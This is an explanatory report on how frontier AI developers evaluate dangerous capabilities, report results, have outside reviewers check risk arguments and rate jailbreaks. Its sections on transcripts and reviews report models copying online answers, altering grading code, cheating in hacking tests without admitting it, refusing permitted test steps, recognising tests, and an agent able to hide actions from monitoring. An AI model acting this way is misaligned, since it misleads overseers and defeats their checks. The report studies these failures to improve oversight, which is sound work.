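A flat curve can still mislead. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a time limit or a cap on the number of steps can flatten the curve artificially. They also ran each test in two ways, telling the model either whether its answers were correct or only that they had been saved. On some tests, being told whether its answers were correct helped the model a great deal, so an evaluator should give the model the feedback that a real attacker would get. Even then, a flat curve shows only that more of the same effort doesn't help, and someone may later find a better technique.

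### Testing with and without safeguards

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, a position paper from the research group FAR.AI, that a release decision needs evaluation results for the model both with and without its safeguards. Testing without safeguards shows what an attacker could get by jailbreaking the model or stealing its weights, while testing with them shows what an ordinary customer can get.

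| Result without safeguards | With safeguards, the model refuses dangerous requests | With safeguards, the model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | Probably safe to release, even as weights | May be safe now, but the safeguards need work before a stronger model arrives |
| Dangerous ability found | May be safe as a restricted online service, but not as weights | Not safe to release until the safeguards improve |

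*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) summarises a case study of models that are now old. OpenAI's GPT‑4o and o1 both correctly answered 70 to 75% of a set of questions about hazardous chemistry. When the researchers turned the questions into realistic requests for help with a chemical weapon, GPT‑4o complied with about half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. A test of knowledge alone would have made the two models look equally dangerous. The researchers had no access to versions of the models without safeguards and chose their cut-offs arbitrarily, so the study illustrates the method but doesn't measure the risk.

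In early 2025, few companies reported results for their models both with and without safeguards. OpenAI did so for o1. Anthropic reported on a "low-refusal" version of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models without defining the term, and Google tested Gemini 1.5 only with its safeguards. Meta published one sentence about Llama 3.1's chemical and biological risks.

Testing a model with its refusals in place gives only a lower bound on the harm it could do, since someone may invent a new jailbreak. Testing without refusals requires a separate version of the model. A developer that trains refusals and abilities together has to build this version specially and then protect it from theft.

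### Checking the transcripts

A transcript records what the model wrote and did during a run. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, read hundreds of transcripts and collected cases in which the score misrepresented the model's ability. Some models had looked up the answers online or altered the code that graded them. Other scores were wrong because of flaws in the test. A scoring bug understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's result on one test by 16%, and overly strict marking understated Claude Opus 4.5's on another by 17%.

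The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, found in its transcripts of Cybench's hacking exercises that GPT‑5 had used online solutions three times and o3 once. It identified no cases for the other models. Cheating is much more widespread now. In July 2026 AISI reported that five newer models had all attempted to cheat in its hacking tests. According to CyberScoop, the models didn't reliably admit it when asked and often didn't mention it in their reasoning. Evaluators therefore have to examine what a model did rather than rely on its own account.

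Nobody can read thousands of long transcripts in full, so Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, recommend starting with suspicious ones, such as runs that succeeded in very few steps, stopped at the token limit, or solved a hard task when the model had failed easier ones. In their example, a model did unexpectedly badly on Cybench, and the transcripts showed that it had declined some steps as "too dangerous" or had stopped halfway. Searching for words such as "sorry" missed many of these refusals, because models phrase them in different ways. Evaluators can use another language model to find refusals, but they then need to compare a sample of its judgements with human judgements.

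Evaluators should examine successes and failures with equal care for every model in the comparison. An evaluator who looks for cheating only when a score is alarming, or for broken tasks only when a score is disappointing, will push the result towards what they expected. Kirgis and colleagues argue that reading transcripts costs far less than running more tests, so a limited budget is a poor reason to skip it.

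### How much can ten attempts show?

Claude Mythos Preview's early version completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Its observed success rate was 30%, but ten attempts leave the true rate very uncertain. A common method for small samples, the Wilson interval, uses the observed rate p, the number of attempts n and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

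With p = 0.3 and n = 10, this is (0.49 ± 0.34) / 1.38, or about 11% to 60%. The result is therefore compatible with both a model that usually fails and one that usually succeeds.

A model that fails every attempt at a task may still be able to do it. A model with a true success rate of 26% would fail ten independent attempts about 5% of the time, since (1 − 0.26)¹⁰ ≈ 0.05. Ten failures therefore rule out only success rates above about 26% at the usual one-sided 95% confidence level, and further failures lower that limit slowly.

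| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still plausible | Chance of at least one success in 20 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Over 99% |
| 30 | 10% | 86% |
| 59 | 5% | 64% |
| 299 | 1% | 18% |

The last column matters because many attackers can keep trying. A developer that wants to rule out a 1% success rate on a cyber range needs about 300 runs with no successes. Those runs would cost about $50,000 at $168 each, the median cost of GPT‑6.2 Astra's successful runs on Zero Energy.

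Repeating a few tasks many times can make a result look more certain than it is. Suppose a model attempts each of ten tasks 100 times, always solving three and never solving the other seven. An evaluator who treats these as 1,000 independent attempts gets a 95% confidence interval of 27% to 33%. That is roughly right for these ten tasks. But if the tasks are meant to represent all similar tasks, the evaluator has only ten independent observations, and the interval is about 11% to 60%.

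NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. NIST tried its method on 22 models and three benchmarks. The method also estimates how hard each question is, which helps evaluators see where the uncertainty comes from.

AISI calculates uncertainty ranges for its hacking tests by resampling both the tasks and the runs. The ranges for Mythos Preview and GPT‑5.5 extended very far upward because both models solved nearly all of even the longest tasks. A range like this is a sign that the test is saturated.

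### Letting outsiders repeat the test

Some errors remain after all these checks because the same team repeats them every time. An outsider who reruns the test may catch them, and can also find out whether the developer published only its best runs. Charnock and colleagues point out that outsiders need lasting access to the model version the developer tested, even after an update replaces it.

Reliable measurements also need good records. The International Network wants evaluators to keep the full transcripts, the code version, the prompts, the settings and the name of the company that ran the model. The company's name matters because some companies serve a compressed copy of the model that performs worse than the original.

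Some details of a test of weapons knowledge are too dangerous to publish. McCaslin and colleagues allow a developer to leave them out if it shows them to an independent body, such as AISI, and publishes that body's statement about them. A similar statement about Amazon's report on Claude Fable 5 would have let outsiders judge Anthropic's comparison with weaker models without seeing the exploits.

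### What reporting standards require, and how far companies comply

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups, which cover the threat, the design and marking of the test, elicitation, the model's scores, comparison scores and interpretation. For example, a developer should report which safeguards were on, how many runs it did and how much time it had to interpret the results before release. The criteria apply only to the reporting, so a developer that honestly describes a bad test can still get full marks.

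Reed and colleagues applied the STREAM standard to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports predate the standard, so the results provide a baseline and don't measure later compliance. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one biology test. The best results for the Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reports were 11 of 23 and 5 of 19.

Reed and colleagues compared three companies' reports on 23 criteria. Sixteen of the criteria were at least partly met by one or more of the reports, so each company could have improved a good deal just by copying the others. All three reports failed to meet the other seven. None of the companies fully described its elicitation or specified which result would have refuted its conclusion.

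Broader assessments from 2026 are mixed. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that five leading companies had published fuller safety frameworks, but that these sometimes still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* concluded that AI companies had become less transparent over the year. Between 2023 and 2024, their average score had risen from 37 to 58 on a transparency index that covers much more than safety tests.

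Government guidance remains voluntary. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presented a draft, NIST AI 800-2, with advice on choosing, running and reporting automatically scored tests. The International Network built on this draft in July with a document that leaves out tests of safeguards, trials with people and the interpretation of results, and mostly refers evaluators elsewhere for tests of models that act on their own. The most detailed official guidance therefore covers the tests that are easiest to run, with much less on the cyber ranges, jailbreak tests and uplift trials that mattered more in the release decisions of 2025 and 2026.

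### A worked example

Suppose a developer tests a new model on 100 recent software flaws and counts a task as solved if the model writes a working exploit. The new model solves 48, while its predecessor solved 4 in last year's published results, so news reports call the new model twelve times better at hacking.

Before the test, the developer wrote down two rules. First, it would treat the new model as adding to the danger if the model beat its predecessor by at least 10 tasks at equal spending and the 95% interval for the gap excluded zero. Second, if the model did add to the danger, the developer would release it publicly only if testers attacking its safeguards could not get more exploits out of it than the best downloadable model produces.

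The predecessor's old score came from a single attempt that cost about $2 per task, but the new model had a budget of $50 per task. With the same budget and tools, the predecessor solves 24. The developer finds in the transcripts that both models sometimes copied the answer from a file left on the test machine, and counts these cases as failures. Finally, it raises the budget to $200 per task and finds that the scores hardly change.

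| Conditions | New model | Predecessor |
|---|---|---|
| Published comparison, $50 against $2 per task | 48 | 4 |
| $50 per task for both | 48 | 24 |
| The same, without copied answers | 40 | 20 |
| $200 per task, without copied answers | 41 | 20 |

The new model's lead has shrunk from twelvefold to twofold, but it still solves 20 more tasks than its predecessor at $50 per task. It solved 23 tasks that its predecessor did not and missed 3 that its predecessor solved. The 95% interval for the difference is 20 ± 1.96 × √(23 + 3 − 20²/100), or about 11 to 29 tasks, so the first rule applies.

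The developer also hires professional exploit writers and gives them two days on each of 20 randomly chosen tasks. They solve 7 without AI help, and the new model solves 8 of the same 20. The sample is too small to show which is better, but it suggests that $50 now buys roughly what used to take an expert days. The model would mainly save time for attackers who already employ such experts, but it would give other attackers an ability they lacked.

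The best downloadable model solves 14 of the 100 tasks. Testers attacking the new model's safeguards get 30 working exploits out of it. Under the second rule, the developer has to postpone the public release and improve the safeguards, though it can give the model to vetted defenders in the meantime. The developer might have withheld the model from everyone because of the original headline, while a sceptic who considered only the collapse of the lead might have released it at once.

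### What better tests cannot do

Repeating tests doesn't reveal an ability that nobody thought to test. The model in the example might also be unusually good at tricking employees into giving up their passwords, and a perfect measurement of its exploit writing would not show this. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored near zero on committing to look for previously unknown risks. Letting skilled outsiders explore a model freely would uncover some of these risks, but the developer could never be sure that none remained. Careful measurement also doesn't solve the problem of models that recognise a test, since it may only measure more precisely how they behave when tested.

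Evaluations are often limited more by time than by money. The model runs in the table, plus the run of the downloadable model, would cost about $55,000, which a large developer can easily afford. The exploit writers would need a total of 40 working days, and checking transcripts and attacking the safeguards would take longer still. Outside testers have sometimes had only a few days with a model.

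Developers can do much of this work before the new model exists. They can write the decision rules, run the older and downloadable models, and collect the experts' results months ahead. Only running the new model, checking its transcripts and attacking its safeguards have to wait.

The International Network doesn't say which practices an evaluator with few resources should put first. Running an older model with the same spending and checking the transcripts are good candidates, because both take few resources and either can change a result greatly. If the remaining tests aren't finished by the planned date, a developer can postpone the release. If it isn't publishing the weights, it can instead release the model with tight limits and relax them as results come in.

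## How can the judgements drawn from them be made more reliable?

Even with good measurements, a developer has to estimate much of the risk, including how many people would try to misuse a model and how long its filters would hold. Intelligence agencies routinely make judgements of this kind. After its agencies wrongly judged that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, the United States gave them common rules for writing down such judgements, and researchers have since tested some of these rules in experiments.

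### Words, numbers and confidence

Intelligence Community Directive 203, which dates from 2007 and took roughly its present form in 2015, requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives and tell readers about significant disagreements between agencies. The words analysts use to express probabilities have fixed meanings.

| Terms | Probability |
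|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent, a senior CIA estimator, explained why words for probability need fixed meanings. In 1951 his office had called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent meant odds of about 65 to 35. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their odds ranged from 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20.

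A table of definitions helps only if readers look at it. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues tested the directive's terms on 924 people. Without guidance, readers' interpretations matched the official meaning 32% of the time. Putting the range in brackets after the term raised this to 66%, but letting readers click through to the full table barely helped.

Readers lose information when an analyst states a probability in words instead of numbers, even if they interpret the words precisely. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) rounded 888,328 numerical forecasts of world events to match common verbal scales, including the one for intelligence analysts. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate.

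A worse problem for AI is that the directive's scale stops at 1%. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment in its models is "very unlikely". Someone used to the directive would take that to mean 5 to 20%, which is far too high if the possible result is a catastrophe. The first section's example had a cut-off of 0.2%, and the directive has no term that distinguishes risks above that level from risks below it. A developer making such a claim needs to give a number, or at least a range.

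The directive also forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. Probability is how likely the event is, while confidence reflects how good the evidence is and so how far the estimate might move. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, it could have written that the probability was, say, 40%, and added separately that its confidence was low because it had tested for only a few days. Readers would then have known that further testing might change OpenAI's assessment, as another fortnight of testing did.

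Rating sources well is harder. Many armed forces use a two-part code, with a letter from A to F for the source's reliability and a number from 1 to 6 for the information's credibility. Senator Warner's account of Mythos and the classified systems might get B6, meaning that the source is usually reliable but nobody outside could judge the information. But *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production* (Irwin and Mandel, 2019) describes evidence that people tend to give matching grades, such as B2 or C3, so the two scales work much like one. A developer would probably learn more from a sentence on how the source knows than from the code.

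### Do analytic techniques improve judgement?

Richards Heuer of the CIA devised the best-known technique, the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). An analyst lists every plausible explanation across the top of a table and every piece of evidence down the side, then marks whether each piece fits each explanation. The analyst is supposed to look for evidence against each explanation and keep the one with the least, because evidence that fits every explanation doesn't help the analyst choose between them.

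Anthropic found hardly any misuse of its Fable and Mythos-class models. Its safeguards may have worked, attackers may not have needed such strong models, or Anthropic may have missed the misuse, and the finding doesn't help us tell these explanations apart. Anthropic could learn more by having its own staff stage realistic misuse. If its monitors missed most of it, that would be strong evidence that they wouldn't have caught real attackers either.

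The experiments on ACH are discouraging, though. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had just learned the technique with colleagues who used no particular method. The ACH group was better at judging which information was useful, but its final probabilities were slightly less accurate. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) found that trained analysts skipped some of the steps. The evidence that ACH reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and the technique may have made judgements less consistent. The two papers share authors and probably participants, so their results shouldn't be treated as independent.

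In an older experiment, reported in *Confirmation bias in complex analyses* (2008), Lehner, Adelman and colleagues found that analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) reduced confirmation bias, but only among people with no professional experience of analysis.

The results are probably weak partly because the table records whether evidence fits but not how strongly, and because analysts can easily count related evidence several times. For example, five reports from one informant fill five rows. Bayes' rule handles both problems, but it requires people to put numbers on their judgements.

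Simple arithmetic did much better than analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, then averaged them across analysts. This cut the average error by 61%. A developer could do the averaging in an afternoon by collecting probabilities from ten people before the most senior person gives an opinion in a meeting. Averaging won't correct an error that all ten share, such as mistaking a weak test for a strong one.

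### Keeping score

A developer can find out whether its judgements are accurate only by recording them as forecasts and checking them against what happens. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

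The score punishes padding. Suppose the evidence supports 10% and an analyst reports 30% to be safe. On average the padded forecast scores

0.1 × (1 − 0.3)² + 0.9 × 0.3² = 0.13,

while an honest 10% scores 0.09. One forecast can't reveal the padding, but twenty might. At a true rate of 10%, about two of the twenty events would happen, and someone whose 30% forecasts were correct would see so few only about 4% of the time.

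Training also helps a little. Chang, Chen and colleagues report in *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) that less than an hour of instruction improved scores by 6 to 11% in a four-year forecasting tournament funded by the US intelligence agencies.

Nobody can score forecasts of catastrophes that way, because there will be too few catastrophes. But a developer can score the smaller forecasts on which its larger judgement depends, such as how likely outsiders are to find a universal jailbreak within 90 days, or whether a downloadable model will match the developer's own at writing exploits by June.

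A few forecasts of this sort can already be checked. AISI expected no model released in 2026 to solve its Zero Energy range, and Anthropic's team expected models as good as Mythos Preview to take at least six months to become widely available. Both developments came sooner than expected. By contrast, the experts who predicted the results of Active Site's laboratory trial expected too much of AI. These are far too few cases to establish a pattern, but they suggest that a general instruction to be more cautious, or less, would improve judgements in one field and worsen them in another.

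### Safety arguments that name their assumptions

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. Engineers in older high-risk industries have used safety cases for decades. Their main advantage over a list of test results is that a critic can point to the exact claim that fails.

Anthropic's August report is organised in this way. Its argument about misalignment has eight main claims, several of which are divided into smaller ones. The argument treats threats that the company could reverse separately from those it could not. Four smaller claims support the view that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. They draw on experience with earlier models, experiments in training models to misbehave, how Anthropic trained these particular models, and its alignment tests.

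The four lines of evidence are less reassuring than four independent ones would be, because most of them assume that a misaligned model would have shown some sign of it. This is the report's Claim 1, that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities". Suppose each of four checks would miss a misaligned model 30% of the time. If the misses are independent, all four checks fail together in fewer than 1% of cases. If there is also a 20% chance that the model can fool every check, the probability that all four fail rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3⁴, or about 21%. Almost all of that 21% comes from the chance that the shared assumption is wrong, so a fifth check of the same kind would barely reduce it.

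Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations section that models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes. Writing the argument out is useful mainly because outsiders can see which assumptions to challenge. The report also includes a review by Claude, the company's model. This review may catch inconsistencies that tired people miss, but it adds little support to a claim about whether Claude models hide things.

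The person who decides on a release may not understand even a good safety case. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that safety cases are losing their value as evidence of understanding, because companies write them in a hurry and increasingly with AI. They want the decision-maker to sign a statement of what they understand, what they don't, and whether the gaps matter. They also want the decision-maker to show that they can explain the argument, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it.

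Barrett and colleagues tried this method on a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent, and on the argument of a book about human extinction. Applying it changed the design of the fictional system as well as the paperwork. They also devised tests of the decision-maker's understanding but haven't yet tried them on anyone, so we don't know whether a busy chief executive would take one.

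### What METR found when it reviewed Anthropic

Outside reviewers have been assessing whole risk arguments for only about a year. After reviewing a pilot report by Anthropic, METR (2025) agreed with its argument that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR's later reviews were more critical. In March, METR (2026) objected that Claude Opus 4.6 might recognise when it was being tested, which would weaken the evidence from Anthropic's alignment assessment. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

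On October 20, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) responded to the August report with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one.

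METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not most of the argument for it. This matters for the next model because an argument based on good safeguards might still hold for a stronger model, while one based on limited ability gets weaker with each release. The models reviewed were already three months old when the review appeared.

The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and these led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to remove each example, but together the cuts made the company look better. An outsider who read only the public report would have been too reassured and could not have known it.

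Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have cut passages or blocked publication, but it made no cuts and the reviewers changed no conclusions. Two other assessments that autumn had different terms. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher into OpenAI for three weeks. Among other things, the researchers found a way for an AI agent to hide hundreds of its actions from monitoring. METR also had far more access for its November review of Anthropic's claims about automated research.

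| Review | What the reviewers could see | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, misalignment, October | The internal risk report | Anthropic could cut or veto |
| OpenAI, monitoring of its agents, October | Code, documents and some technical staff | Public summary only; OpenAI could cut, and reviewers couldn't disclose the cuts |
| Anthropic, automated research, November | A private version of the report and extensive other internal data | Anthropic could cut, but METR could disclose this and whether its findings depended on the missing material |

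The terms of the November review look like the best of the three for readers, although they still have a drawback. Anthropic's cuts limited what METR could publish about how fast the company's research was accelerating, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this when they published.

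### Are the reviewers independent enough?

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic argues that it can't publish some safety-relevant information because doing so would help attackers or competitors, so trusted outsiders should see that information and report their conclusions. It wants these evaluators to be experts who hold no shares in the company.

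Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, that its people have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building shared with some of them. An accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside from an audit. Anthropic can also withdraw any authority it grants. Gyges finds Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank supervisors badly misleading because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

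METR's record is a partial answer to the charge of bias. It takes no payment for its assessments, though companies give it access and computing credits, and it has twice in 2026 published that an Anthropic argument was inadequate, which a captured reviewer would be unlikely to do. Using several reviewers with different funders and different friends would also help with bias. The objection that reviewers lack authority is much stronger. Nothing in METR's October findings obliged Anthropic to change anything, and if a company vetoes a review altogether, the public may never learn that there was one. Only a law or a binding contract would help with this problem.

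### A scale for rating jailbreaks

The shutdown of Claude Fable 5 showed the need for an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. When Anthropic brought the model back, it proposed a common scale, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It later published a fuller version called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, still labelled an early draft. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

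Raters score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the scores:

- Capability gain: how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools that already exist.
- Breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

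If the capability gain is zero, the rating is CJS-0 whatever the other scores would have been. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level, which raters may raise if, for instance, the jailbreak exposed a critical new flaw in widely used software or no fix is expected.

Suppose a researcher spends two months finding a way to make a public model write working exploits for memory flaws in image-viewing software. The method works on most such flaws, usually on the first attempt, and no other public tool can do the same. The researcher tells only the model's developer.

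| Criterion | At the private report | After the technique leaks | After a downloadable model can do the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | High | High | None |
| Breadth | Moderate | Moderate | Not needed |
| Ease of weaponisation | High | High | Not needed |
| Discoverability | None | Full | Not needed |
| Consequence | Serious; some time to fix it | More serious; fix it at once | CJS-0 |

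The jailbreak is the same in all three columns, but its rating depends on what other tools can already do. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in a common piece of logging software. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw in December 2021 would have been severe, but today it would rate zero because every scanner detects it. Likewise, Amazon's report on Fable 5 should rate zero or close to it if Anthropic was right that much weaker models could do the same work. Officials using the scale would have had to ask for that comparison before they acted, which is the best argument for having a scale.

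The jailbreak scale inherits some of its weaknesses from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that Anthropic modelled the scale on CVSS. People apply CVSS inconsistently. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues asked 59 users to rate the same flaws a second time, and 68% gave different severity ratings from their first. Nobody should rely on the jailbreak scale until several teams have separately rated the same jailbreaks and compared their ratings.

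Capability gain is the most important criterion and also the easiest to dispute. A developer benefits from finding that weaker models could provide the same help, while a government that wants to act benefits from finding that they couldn't. The draft also gives more weight to help for experts than to help for novices, yet some analysts expect unskilled criminals and states to gain most from these models. Because the baseline rises with every release, each new jailbreak may score low even as attackers overall become much more capable.

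The rule that raters may only raise the level builds caution into the estimate, where the decision-maker can't see it. It would be better to let raters correct the score in either direction and require them to explain each correction.

A scale is also useless for jailbreaks that nobody reports. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praises Anthropic's reporting programme because anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a secrecy agreement and may publish it once the timing is agreed. But the programme pays nothing and covers only hacking with Fable 5, and most other developers exclude jailbreaks from theirs.

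### Decisions that tolerate mistakes

Some risk judgements will still be wrong, so a developer should prefer decisions that it can correct. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, would do 5 units of harm a month if it is, and brings 6 units of benefit however the developer releases it. If the developer offers it online and withdraws it after two months of harm, the expected harm is 0.1 × 5 × 2 = 1 unit. If it publishes the weights and the harm continues for 20 months until defences can stop it, the expected harm is 0.1 × 5 × 20 = 10 units. The 6 units of benefit therefore justify the online release but not publishing the weights.

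The advantage depends on somebody noticing the harm. If harm from the online product goes undetected for a year, the expected harm reaches 6 units and cancels the benefit. Withdrawing the product also never undoes everything, because it can't recover stolen data and a customer may have used the model's answers to train another model.

When deciding whether to publish a model's weights, the developer should count as the benefit only what publication adds to an online release, since online access would serve most users. That is often much less than the model's whole value, though it can be large for researchers who need to study the weights or for users who can't send their data to another company. The developer can also release the model online first and decide about the weights a few months later, after seeing how people misuse it and giving testers time to find out what more they can get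 it to do.

Staged access follows the same reasoning. In a reply reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei writes that the company had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but held them back from the public until it had stronger safeguards in June. He thinks this probably used up a good part of Anthropic's several-month lead, but gave many companies time to secure their systems. However, a stage like this protects defenders better than it informs the developer. Vetted security teams are unlikely to misuse the model, so four months without misuse among them are weak evidence of what the public would do. To learn that, a developer needs an intermediate stage with ordinary users and tight limits.

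A restriction should come with a date and a test for lifting it. In its draft on jailbreaks, Anthropic expects to block exploit writing and similar work in Fable 5 "until we have better controls" on who is using the model, but outsiders can't tell when Anthropic has met that condition. The developer in the previous section's worked example could avoid this problem by publishing its rule and setting a retest for March 1. The rule was that testers must not get more exploits out of the protected model than the best downloadable model produces. Testers got 30, and the downloadable model produced 14. If a new downloadable model produces 32 by March 1, the protected model would pass with 30, and the restriction should end even if the filters haven't improved.

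If the date passes and nobody has done the test, it is reasonable to lift a filter on a public product by default, because this forces the developer to justify the burden on users and the developer can restore the filter later. Model weights have to stay private by default.

Expiry dates are easy to defeat. The US Congress put one on 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 and later made 14 of them permanent. A developer can likewise renew a restriction by habit, choose a test it knows the model will pass, train the model on the test, or change the rules. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, another post by Mowshowitz, objects that Anthropic can rewrite its safety policy whenever it likes and has already broken promises that people relied on, so everything ultimately depends on trust. Amodei defends the changes as necessary flexibility.

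A developer that can never revise a bad threshold will make bad decisions with it. One option is to let the developer change a test or a date only before it has seen the results, and to have someone outside the company keep the original version and run the retest. A determined company could still ignore the result, but it would have to do so publicly, as long as the outside reviewer is free to publish without its permission.
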